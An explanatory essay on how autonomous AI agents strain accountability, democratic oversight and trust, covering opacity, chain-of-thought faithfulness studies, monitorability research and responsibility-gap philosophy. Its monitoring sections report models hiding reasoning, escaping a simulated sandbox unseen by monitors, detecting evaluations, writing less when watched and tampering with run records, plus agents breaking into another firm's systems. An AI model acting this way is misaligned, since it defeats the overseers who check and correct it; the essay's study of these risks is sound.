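# Autonomous AI and the erosion of trust, accountability and democratic oversight

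## What do trust, accountability and democratic oversight consist of?

An autonomous system is a computer system that decides on actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Private firms and governments use such systems for tasks such as steering vehicles, granting or refusing loans, and scheduling emergency crews' shifts. The newest kind is the AI agent, which runs on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses its own steps and tools.

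Critics say that autonomous systems weaken accountability, because nobody has to explain a harmful action and bear the consequences. They also say that regulators are losing sight of what they supervise, and that the public is losing trust. These claims are separate, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. People may keep trusting a system that no regulator can inspect, for example. Testing the claims requires being clear about what accountability, oversight and trust each consist of, and what makes an AI system autonomous.

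### Autonomous systems and the people behind them

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. The human user keeps goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, while the agent gets solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. The agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks, revises its plan as information comes in, uses software tools and other AI systems, and acts directly on the outside world, for example by making a payment. The people who set the goal may therefore not foresee what the agent does to reach it. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, since an agent that divides a broad goal into narrower ones is in effect setting goals too. But it identifies what is new for a regulator or a court, which is that no person chose the agent's act, even though a person chose the goal it served.

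Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, object to using verbs such as "decide" and "choose" for machines, which on their view only execute processes. These verbs are hard to avoid, and readers can take them as shorthand. Wood and Rebera worry about systems that act without human input. In their military example, software that wrongly labels an unarmed person a threat does little damage if an operator has to look at the footage before anything happens, but it may kill that person if it is part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets.

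Several organisations are usually involved in one agent. A developer builds and trains the underlying model, one or more suppliers adapt it into a product for a particular use, and a deployer puts the finished system to work. The affected person bears the result without having run anything. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, uses "deployer" in this sense, whereas Reed and colleagues use it for the supplier.) Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided among these organisations. The developer knows the model's limitations but not what everyone downstream will use it for, while the deployer knows the use but may never have heard of the limitations. The supplier, often smaller and less technically able than the developer, customises the model for the setting where harm occurs.

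In a hypothetical case, a government benefits office pays a disabled claimant a monthly sum. The office uses an AI agent to find people who no longer qualify and stop their payments. A supplier made the agent by adapting a model that a large developer had trained. The agent consults several databases, wrongly marks the claimant as no longer eligible, stops the payment and sends a letter. No official looks at the file before the payment stops, and the claimant misses the rent.

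### Accountability

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I of England made landholders render a count of what they owned. Authorities now answer to citizens instead, and the word's meaning has broadened. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, which found 113 different conceptions of it. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given European Union body was subject to accountability at all, and many writers on AI have since adopted his definition.

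Bovens's account of accountability is easiest to follow if we imagine that a human caseworker, rather than an agent, had stopped the payment and the claimant had appealed to a tribunal. The office is the actor, and the tribunal is the forum, the specific body the actor answers to. In other cases the forum might be a minister, a parliament, an ombudsman or a journalist. The office has a duty to tell the tribunal what it did and to justify it. The tribunal can question whether the account is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can pass judgement. The office may face consequences, from a fine or a court order to the discomfort of having to answer in front of television cameras. Bovens would not call the arrangement accountability if any of these elements were missing.

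Scholars have argued most about the last element, consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens holds that accountability differs from merely providing information because a penalty is possible, even if nobody imposes one. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens nevertheless wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Redress probably matters more to the claimant than punishment. Besides sanctions, Cranefield and Oren list correction of the error, compensation, and changes to prevent a recurrence as the remedies people expect when a public service fails them.

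On this definition, transparency, which means making information available to outsiders, is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If the office published its agent's error rate on a website, no particular body would have to read it, and the office would not have to answer questions about it. A forum also needs standards to judge by, which *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, lists as a separate element. The law is usually detailed about whether a claimant qualifies for a payment, but whether an office should have let an agent stop payments is much less settled. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, warns that standards are particularly fluid around new technologies.

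Bovens assumed that the actor was a person or an organisation. Writers on AI disagree about whether it could be a machine. Kun complains that people cannot question or sanction today's AI, as though the AI itself should be accountable, yet Kun's working definition refers to questioning a "responsible party". Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give accounts and demand them from one another. Busuioc places the duty on the providers of a system and the public bodies that adopt it. Part of Busuioc's case was that, in 2020, algorithms in government mostly advised officials, who then made the decision. That reasoning doesn't cover an agent that stops payments by itself, but the conclusion still looks right. An agent can produce an explanation of uncertain value on request, but it has no money or licence that a regulator could take away, and only the organisations behind it can repay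 the claimant.

If the agent again takes the caseworker's place and nobody can say why it stopped the payment, the tribunal still has an actor before it and full power to ask questions. But the duty to explain and justify the decision goes unmet, which leaves the tribunal little to question. It can still see that the claimant qualified and order the office to pay. It cannot tell whether the error was a one-off or is about to affect a thousand other claimants, which defeats one of the purposes Bovens gives for accountability, that public bodies should learn from their failures.

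Some accountability remains, because the office can still explain why it gave the agent power over payments, what tests it ran first, and how quickly it dealt with complaints. But if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the office can account honestly for its testing and there may still be no one to blame for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

A different problem arises when somebody could explain the error, but the office blames the supplier, the supplier blames the developer, and the developer blames the office for a use the developer never intended. Here the first step fails because the tribunal cannot settle which actor owes it an account, so nobody faces consequences. Bovens discusses a version of this as the problem of many hands, in which outsiders find it hard to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Courts and inspectors often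 avoid this problem by treating the organisation as a single actor.

That works within one organisation, but an AI supply chain runs across three, and each of them may be telling the truth. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. A tribunal could restore an actor to hold to account by making the office answerable for whatever its agent does. But this would penalise the office for risks it could neither see nor control, and it would not bring in the firms that could fix the fault.

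### Democratic oversight

A tribunal deals with one claimant at a time. Whether the office should run such an agent at all is a question for democratic oversight, meaning the supervision of firms and government by legislatures, courts, regulators answerable to them, and an informed public. Political scientists often describe this oversight as a chain. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary democracy as a system of delegation and accountability. In Bovens's description, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of it to civil servants and more or less independent bodies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, so everyone in the middle of the chain is an actor who answers to the link above and a forum to which the link below answers.

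Where a private firm uses AI, the chain runs from voters to the legislature, then to a regulator, then to the firm, and finally to the system. The regulator delegates nothing to the firm, which answers because a law obliges it to. Each link has to know particular things about the next:

- Voters need to know what their representatives did about a problem, for instance which laws they passed and whom they questioned, because voters' main penalty is to elect someone else.
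- The legislature needs to know whether the regulator uses its powers, and to what effect.
- The regulator needs to know which systems the firm runs, what risks the firm has identified, and what happened when a safeguard failed. Regulators have generally assumed that firms can predict the risks of their own activities and explain any failure of control, and Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI undermines both assumptions.
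- The firm needs to know what its system does, and enough of what the developer and supplier know to judge where it is likely to go wrong.

A firm that does not understand its own agent has little to tell a regulator, however strong the regulator's powers. The regulator then has little to tell parliament.

The upper links were weak before AI agents arrived. The UK has around 90 regulators, and the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) found that Parliament scrutinised them in a reactive and piecemeal way. Because voters cannot remove a regulator as they can an MP, the committee thought the gap serious enough to justify a new statutory office to help Parliament scrutinise regulators. Strøm had already listed ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the drawbacks of parliamentary government in general. Anyone who claims that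 AI is eroding oversight has to show a decline from this already weak starting point.

The benefits office is a public body, so it answers to a minister, who answers to parliament, and also to outside bodies such as a data protection regulator. Suppose this regulator investigates the stopped payment but has no right to see the agent's records, which are on the supplier's computers. An explanation may exist, and the supplier may even have it on file, but the questioning step of Bovens's account fails because the regulator cannot demand information or test what the office chooses to hand over. Any judgement therefore rests on the office's own version of events. To the claimant, this may look the same as the case in which nobody knows why the money stopped, but the remedy is different. A legislature can give the regulator a right of access by passing a law, whereas no law can produce an explanation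 that does not exist.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Claimants who hear of the error may trust the office less, but that is not necessarily a further harm. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a TEDx talk at the Houses of Parliament, calls more trust "a stupid aim". She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and refused to trust the rest. The people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution that wants to be relied on, and other people have to judge it when they decide whether to give or withhold their trust.

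For O'Neill, judging whether someone is trustworthy means judging whether they are competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. One may trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. If a pollster asks people whether they trust greengrocers, they can reasonably reply "To do what?", and they can reply the same way when asked whether they trust AI.

It is unsettled how far these ideas apply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust between people as arguably the dominant case. Competence and reliability apply to an AI agent fairly easily, since an auditor could count how often it stops the wrong payment. Honesty is harder to apply, because *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) ties deception to intention, and it is disputed whether a language model intends anything. In practice, much of the claimant's question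 is about organisations, namely whether the supplier was candid about the agent's faults and whether the office admits the mistakes it finds.

Accountability and trust do not necessarily increase together. Bovens suggests that giving accounts in public can, as a side effect, support citizens' confidence in government. O'Neill is doubtful, and observed in 2002 that reports of mistrust had grown while British schools, hospitals and universities faced more and more audits and targets. But O'Neill also thinks polls are poor evidence of whom people actually trust, so the observation weakens the claim that auditing builds trust more than it shows that auditing lowers it. O'Neill proposes instead that professionals and institutions give their accounts to people with enough time and experience to assess them.

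Ordinary citizens need simpler evidence, and publication alone may not supply it. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, note that people with less time or knowledge often cannot understand or assess what an institution publishes. O'Neill's favourite example of usable evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to the customer. A benefits office would do much the same if it restored a stopped payment on the day of the complaint and investigated afterwards. A claimant could rely on that without understanding the AI agent.

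## Why is it hard to say why an autonomous AI system acted as it did?

A tribunal that asks why an AI agent stopped a claimant's payment may get no answer, for very different reasons. The supplier may refuse to hand over its files, no one on the tribunal may be able to understand them, or the developer's own engineers may still not know after studying everything they have. These are all cases of opacity, meaning that people who need to know how or why a system acted cannot find out, but each needs a different remedy.

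### Secrecy, skill and learned computation

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains them and discusses remedies for each.

Deliberate secrecy is the simplest reason. A firm hides how its system works so that rivals cannot copy it, or so that people cannot game it, as website owners might if Google published exactly how it ranks pages. A benefits office looking for ineligible claimants could likewise argue that disclosure would help people cheat. Because this secrecy is deliberate, a legislature can limit it by narrowing the protection for trade secrets or, where publication really would invite gaming, by appointing auditors to examine the system on the public's behalf.

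The next form of opacity Burrell describes is a lack of technical skill. Even if the office published all its code, most claimants and most tribunal members could not read it. Remedies include teaching more people to program and training journalists to explain code. A tribunal could also appoint an expert, which is probably quicker.

The hardest form of this problem comes from machine learning itself. A machine-learning system forms its own rules by adjusting itself over an enormous number of examples, and those rules need not match any that a person would use or even recognise. Neither law nor education changes that. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the only remedy is to redesign the system so that it doesn't depend on such rules. This need not be a drastic change for a benefits office, because eligibility mostly depends on written criteria that an ordinary program can apply. But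 it doesn't help with tasks that need a language model, such as making sense of claimants' letters.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether people can't understand a system because they lack the skill or because nobody could understand it. Wood and Rebera point out that an expert who could in principle follow a model may fail because it has too many parts, or because the firm replaces it with a new version before the expert has finished reviewing it. They distinguish this from opacity in principle, where no amount of time would help, and think that virtually every system trained on large datasets has both kinds of opacity.

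What one is trying to explain also matters. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes inference opacity, which concerns how a trained network gets from an input to an output, from training opacity, which concerns how training made the network what it is. The claimant mainly wants to know about the inference, because it concerns this one payment. Anyone trying to stop the error from recurring also needs to understand the training.

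### What agents add

Burrell was writing about systems that classify and rank, such as a spam filter, which takes in an email and outputs a label in one step. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it stops a payment. It searches a database, reads the result, chooses what to check next and perhaps writes itself a note. Each result becomes part of the context, the text that the model works from at the next step. If the agent misreads a record early on, the mistake may cause no visible damage until much later, when other conclusions depend on it.

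Explaining why an agent acted means answering many smaller questions, and most of the answers depend on what was in its context at the time. To rerun a step, an expert needs that context and the databases as they were then. The fault may lie outside the model, since a tool can return an out-of-date record. When several agents work together, the messages between them are also part of the explanation.

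One difficulty is the amount of material to review. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes a multiday operation in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One researcher concluded from an analysis of the incident that agents generate so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor them without using more AI (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

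Agents can also remove steps that people used to be able to check. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of opacity, on which a process is opaque if the person responsible cannot survey its steps in time. Opacity in this sense depends partly on the resources needed to survey the steps. A later post, *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), predicts that organisations will redesign their processes around language models and displace surveyable steps. A benefits office, for example, may lose both the caseworker's note and the supervisor's signature. Its decisions would then be harder to explain even if the model itself were no harder to understand than the previous year's.

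But a long trail of steps can also help explain an error. If the log shows that the agent searched for the claimant's name, retrieved the file of somebody else with the same name and then stopped the payment, the tribunal can see what went wrong without having to understand a neural network. A system that produces only a risk score leaves no such record. Some of an agent's errors are therefore easier to explain than those of older systems, provided that someone kept the log and can find the relevant part.

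### A classification that includes the overseer

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, builds on Burrell but takes the viewpoint of an overseer, such as a regulator or a court. Rost examined six arrangements for governing AI, including an analogy from nuclear inspection, and found a different form of opacity in each.

| Form of opacity | What gets in the overseer's way | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
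|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps an understandable system secret | COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending for US courts | Yes |
| Complexity | There is more to review than the overseer can manage | The US Food and Drug Administration, with over 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into engineering specifications | The EU AI Act | Partly |
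| Epistemic | No method exists for verifying the thing in question | Proposals to copy nuclear inspection for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and behaves differently in it | Government testing of new models in the UK | No |
| Self-referential | The organisation under scrutiny designs, runs and interprets the scrutiny | Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers | No |

Rost mainly distinguishes cases by whether the party under scrutiny can adapt to being examined. A sentencing program works the same way after a court has seen its formula. But a model that detects a test may behave well during the test and differently in use, and even an evaluator with full access to its weights and training logs may be unable to predict what it will do. Burrell's scheme does not cover this kind of adaptation, and including it is Rost's most valuable contribution.

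Some of the other additions are less convincing as reasons why a system is hard to explain. When a standards body turns "fairness" into a specification, it obscures what the law requires, but it doesn't hide why a given system acted as it did. Self-referential opacity is the absence of an outside overseer. Disclosure alone wouldn't provide one, as Rost says, but a legislature could create one, however capable the models are.

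Rost also orders the six forms by how far the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. Rost acknowledges that the evidence for this ordering is thin, because one person rated only six cases and the oversight arrangements for the most capable models also happen to have the weakest institutions. The FDA oversees fairly sophisticated devices, yet it showed the least strain of the AI cases in the sample, probably because it has legal powers and long experience. The forms are more useful as a checklist than as a scale. The benefits agent could easily involve several at once: a secretive supplier, more logs than anyone can read, and a model that behaves differently when tested.

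### What an expert can inspect

If a court has dealt with the secrecy and its expert has full access to the model and the supplier's records, the expert can examine several things.

- The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set. Together with the surrounding code they fix how the model responds to any input. In a sense nothing is hidden, which is perhaps why *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* allows that such networks are, in a way, "not opaque at all". But a single weight has no meaning that a person can read off, and the weights are the same for every claimant, so they cannot by themselves explain one decision.
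- The activations are the numbers that the model computes while it handles a particular input. They do belong to the one decision. They don't come with labels either, and researchers have to work out what they represent.
- The inputs and outputs include the agent's instructions, the records it retrieved and the actions it took. The expert can change one detail and run the model again. If the payment stops only when the file contains an old address, then the address mattered. Models often respond differently to the same input, so this takes many runs, and it reveals which facts made a difference without revealing how.
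- The chain of thought is the working that the model writes out before it answers or acts. It is in ordinary language, so a tribunal can read it. But the model generates it in much the same way as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

The expert could also ask the agent afterwards why it stopped the payment, but the answer would be weaker evidence than any of the above. As Crooked Timber observes, a model has no insight into its own internal workings, and somebody would have to check its answer like any other output.

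The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a similar list in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report from May 2026. Overseers can examine activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents. The report drew on 25 expert interviews and found that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. Most of the worry concerns chain of thought, because it is the only item on the list that looks like a reason for what the system did.

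### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer. This is hard to check because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to compare it with. Researchers therefore add a known influence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

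In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six types of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it in 25% of cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. After further training that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the rate stayed below 2%. Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so the omissions were not random.

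Young then tested the six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later model from the makers of DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. So low faithfulness is not a fixed feature of reasoning models, and developers can probably influence it.

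Using a keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a claimant who receives only the agent's letter learns much less than someone who can read its working.

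The percentages are rough. Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on hints inviting the model to agree with somebody's opinion, some of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes the opposite error, in which a model may mention the hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning.

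The objection is partly fair, because any written account leaves things out. But it is weaker when somebody has to answer for a decision. If the claimant's surname changed the outcome, the tribunal needs to know that, even if the rest of the written reasoning is accurate.

It is also unclear how closely exam questions with planted hints resemble an agent's work. A model may be able to answer such a question without any working, so the working it writes may have no effect on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors into a chain of thought and checking whether the rest of the text follows them. It finds that the causal role of the working depends on how difficult the task is. An agent may be unable to do a long task without writing things down, in which case its working would be better evidence than the hint experiments suggest.

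### Is the written working becoming less informative?

A monitor can work from a less complete account of an AI system's behaviour than a tribunal can, because it only has to notice that something is going wrong. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, chain of thought or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

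In 2025 a group that included researchers from AI companies argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, was an imperfect but promising way to monitor it. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports the method's promise with tests in which monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

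UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

According to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. No model tested earlier had managed problems that would take longer than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. When researchers told models to escape a simulated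 restricted environment, recent models more often did so without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

The models behind these results were following explicit instructions, and UK AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out of their working in ordinary use. The mathematics result seems the most important for accountability because it involves no concealment. If an agent can decide a claimant's eligibility without writing anything down, a tribunal will have no working to examine.

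The same tests are relevant to Rost's adversarial form of opacity. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but its good behaviour in a test becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less once they know a monitor is watching. It has also reported agents that tried to tamper with their own run records.

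OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

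If that is right, models may write out less of their reasoning without any developer intending it. Better text prediction contributes much of a model's capability, and a developer is unlikely to give it up to preserve a written record for tribunals. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not deliberate. It disputes a press report that a new technique made the model less transparent. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. Developers have little to gain from such admissions, which is some reason to believe them.

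UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The experts it interviewed for the May report disagreed about whether developers will move to designs that reason entirely in the model's internal state, which would leave no written reasoning to monitor.

### What interpretability can establish about one decision

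If the written working becomes less informative, the activations are the obvious alternative. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal computations represent. They often train a probe, a small program that estimates whether the activations contain some piece of information. For example, a probe might indicate that the benefits agent's model represented the claimant as having moved abroad.

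Activations can reveal things that the chain of thought leaves out. Young mentions research on whether they contain information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the written working. But the model may not use all the information its activations contain. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes. If the agent no longer stops the payment once they suppress the "moved abroad" representation, that is good evidence that the representation helped cause the decision. It is better evidence than a sentence in the chain of thought because it comes from an experiment.

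It still falls well short of a full explanation. A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and other factors may have mattered just as much. The experiment covers one step, but the decision may have emerged from hundreds. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the benefits office and the tribunal usually won't have. Interpretability can support or undermine a proposed explanation of a single decision, but it cannot yet reliably produce a complete one. UK AISI similarly judges that emerging oversight methods are not mature enough to make up for what is eroding. A legal right to an explanation, such as the one in the EU AI Act, doesn't change what anyone can find out.

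### Are human reasons any clearer?

One objection is that expecting AI systems to explain their actions holds them to a standard that people have never met. Crooked Timber notes that human minds are often opaque to each other, and sometimes to themselves. A caseworker who stops a payment out of tiredness or prejudice, for example, may sincerely give some other reason. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* grants that human institutions have always resisted full transparency, and says that AI replaces one form of opacity with another.

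A tribunal reviewing a caseworker's decision mostly looks for a justification, meaning the facts and rules that support the decision. It can check whether the claimant qualified under those rules without knowing what the caseworker was thinking. When the rules are clear, the opacity of a model therefore harms the claimant less than critics often suggest. It does more harm where the official has discretion, because the dispute is then about how much weight each consideration was given.

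UNU argues that a flawed human judgement can be interrogated and appealed, whereas a system making millions of decisions a day renders ordinary challenges "largely illusory". This overstates the problem with appeals, since a tribunal can still order the office to pay, but the point about interrogation is more persuasive. A caseworker has some memory of the file and can be punished for lying, and the tribunal's members know from a lifetime's experience how people make excuses, but none of this helps them judge an AI agent's answer.

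A flaw in a widely used model can recur in every office that runs it, while one caseworker's prejudice affects only one caseload. But an expert can test an agent in a way that is impossible with a caseworker, by running it a thousand times on the same file, changing only the claimant's surname, and counting how often the payment stops. An office that cannot explain a particular decision can still find out whether its agent treats people differently because of their names, so it has less excuse than a human institution for not knowing.

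## Is anyone morally responsible when no person chose the harmful act?

Suppose the benefits office took every reasonable precaution. It tested the agent on thousands of old files, changed the surnames, found no pattern, and only then gave the agent power over payments. A month later the agent makes a mistake that no test had revealed, and a disabled claimant's money stops. Some philosophers think this may be nobody's fault, and that machines that learn will make such cases more common.

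### The argument from knowledge and control

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the starting point for most of the debate. The argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control of it, and responsibility along with control.
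3. A machine that learns while in use has no fixed specification. Its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control it well enough.
4. When such a machine does harm because of what it has learned, nobody meets the conditions, and it would be unjust to blame somebody anyway.

In Matthias's example, people who burn down their house while using a candle are normally to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower fits neither case. It might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and make them miss a meeting, which could be expensive. Nobody told it to do that, but it isn't defective either, because it learns by trial and error and will always make some errors. Society must either give up such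 machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or find a way to deal with this gap in moral and legal responsibility.

Matthias accepts that harms without a culprit are not new. If a NASA technician steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. But Matthias claims that learning machines will produce many more such cases.

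Matthias's argument is weakest in what it counts as knowledge. In a footnote, Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, and says this doesn't settle the question of responsibility, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a given lift will work. But people are often responsible for risks whose victims they could not have named. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the risk without knowing which child, if any, will step into the road. Likewise, if the office knows that its agent wrongly stops about one payment in 200, that knowledge matters morally, even though the office can't predict whose payment will be next.

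The third step also fits today's agents imperfectly. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent is in use, so the office can test the same version it will run, which nobody can do with Matthias's lift. The agent is still hard to predict because nobody can read its learned rules and because claimants' files vary widely. But even if the office cannot predict what the agent will try to do, it may be able to limit what the agent is allowed to do. Matthias also observes that a machine acts out of its makers' sight and that they may hear of a fault only when it is too late to step in, which applies better to agents than to lifts.

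### A weapon that chooses its own targets

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to a deliberate killing. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it calculated that killing them was better than having to guard them as prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be put on trial when an AI does it.

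The programmers might be responsible. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can, by definition, make choices its programmers did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural person to hold responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

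The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires that the machine be able to suffer in a way that would make us sympathize with it if it turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable weapon can suffer in this way. The weapon is like a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too young to bear responsibility.

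Sparrow then adds a premise that Matthias does not need, which is that a war is just only if somebody can be responsible for each death in it. He thinks we owe even an enemy at least this much respect, and he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. An army could rule that the officer is responsible for whatever the weapon does, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the officer, even though it would avoid an injustice to the dead.

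The argument depends on a strong notion of autonomy, and Sparrow admits to leaving its nature "somewhat mysterious". Sparrow treated the weapons of 2007 like artillery. The benefits agent is arguably closer to artillery too, because the office starts it knowing that some payments will be wrongly stopped. But no one at the office chooses which claimants lose their money, whereas an artillery officer chooses where to aim.

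### Blame for the decision to deploy

The most common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody decided to use the machine, and that this decision can itself be blameworthy. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted that particular accident, but is plainly responsible for it because they failed to take reasonable care. An engineer who knew the risk was high and went ahead anyway would be even more blameworthy.

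Matthias allows for this reply. He says in another footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he regards that as a different question and doubts that a safer alternative would always exist.

Königs counts a case as a responsibility gap only if nobody can fairly be blamed and the system's autonomy is the reason. Such gaps can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs therefore challenges those who believe in gaps to describe human conduct that is blameless when it leads an autonomous system to cause damage but would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do so, and says that nobody has met this challenge.

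Comparing the benefits office's agent with a caseworker, instead of an ordinary machine, may provide a partial answer. A caseworker who stopped a payment after opening the wrong person's file would be careless, and the claimant could fairly blame them. If a thoroughly tested agent makes the same mistake, perhaps nobody has been careless. Königs objects to defining responsibility gaps by comparison with an imagined human, because whether that human would be to blame depends on the details we imagine. The objection is weaker where an office has replaced real caseworkers with an agent, since we know how they worked and what people blamed them for.

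Responsibility then depends on what counts as reasonable care. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that a bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept AI accidents on similar terms, provided the risks are as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because it is disputed whether anyone can set standards of care for AI as people have for bridges. Until such standards exist for AI agents that stop people's benefits, critics may disagree about whether an official was careful or negligent.

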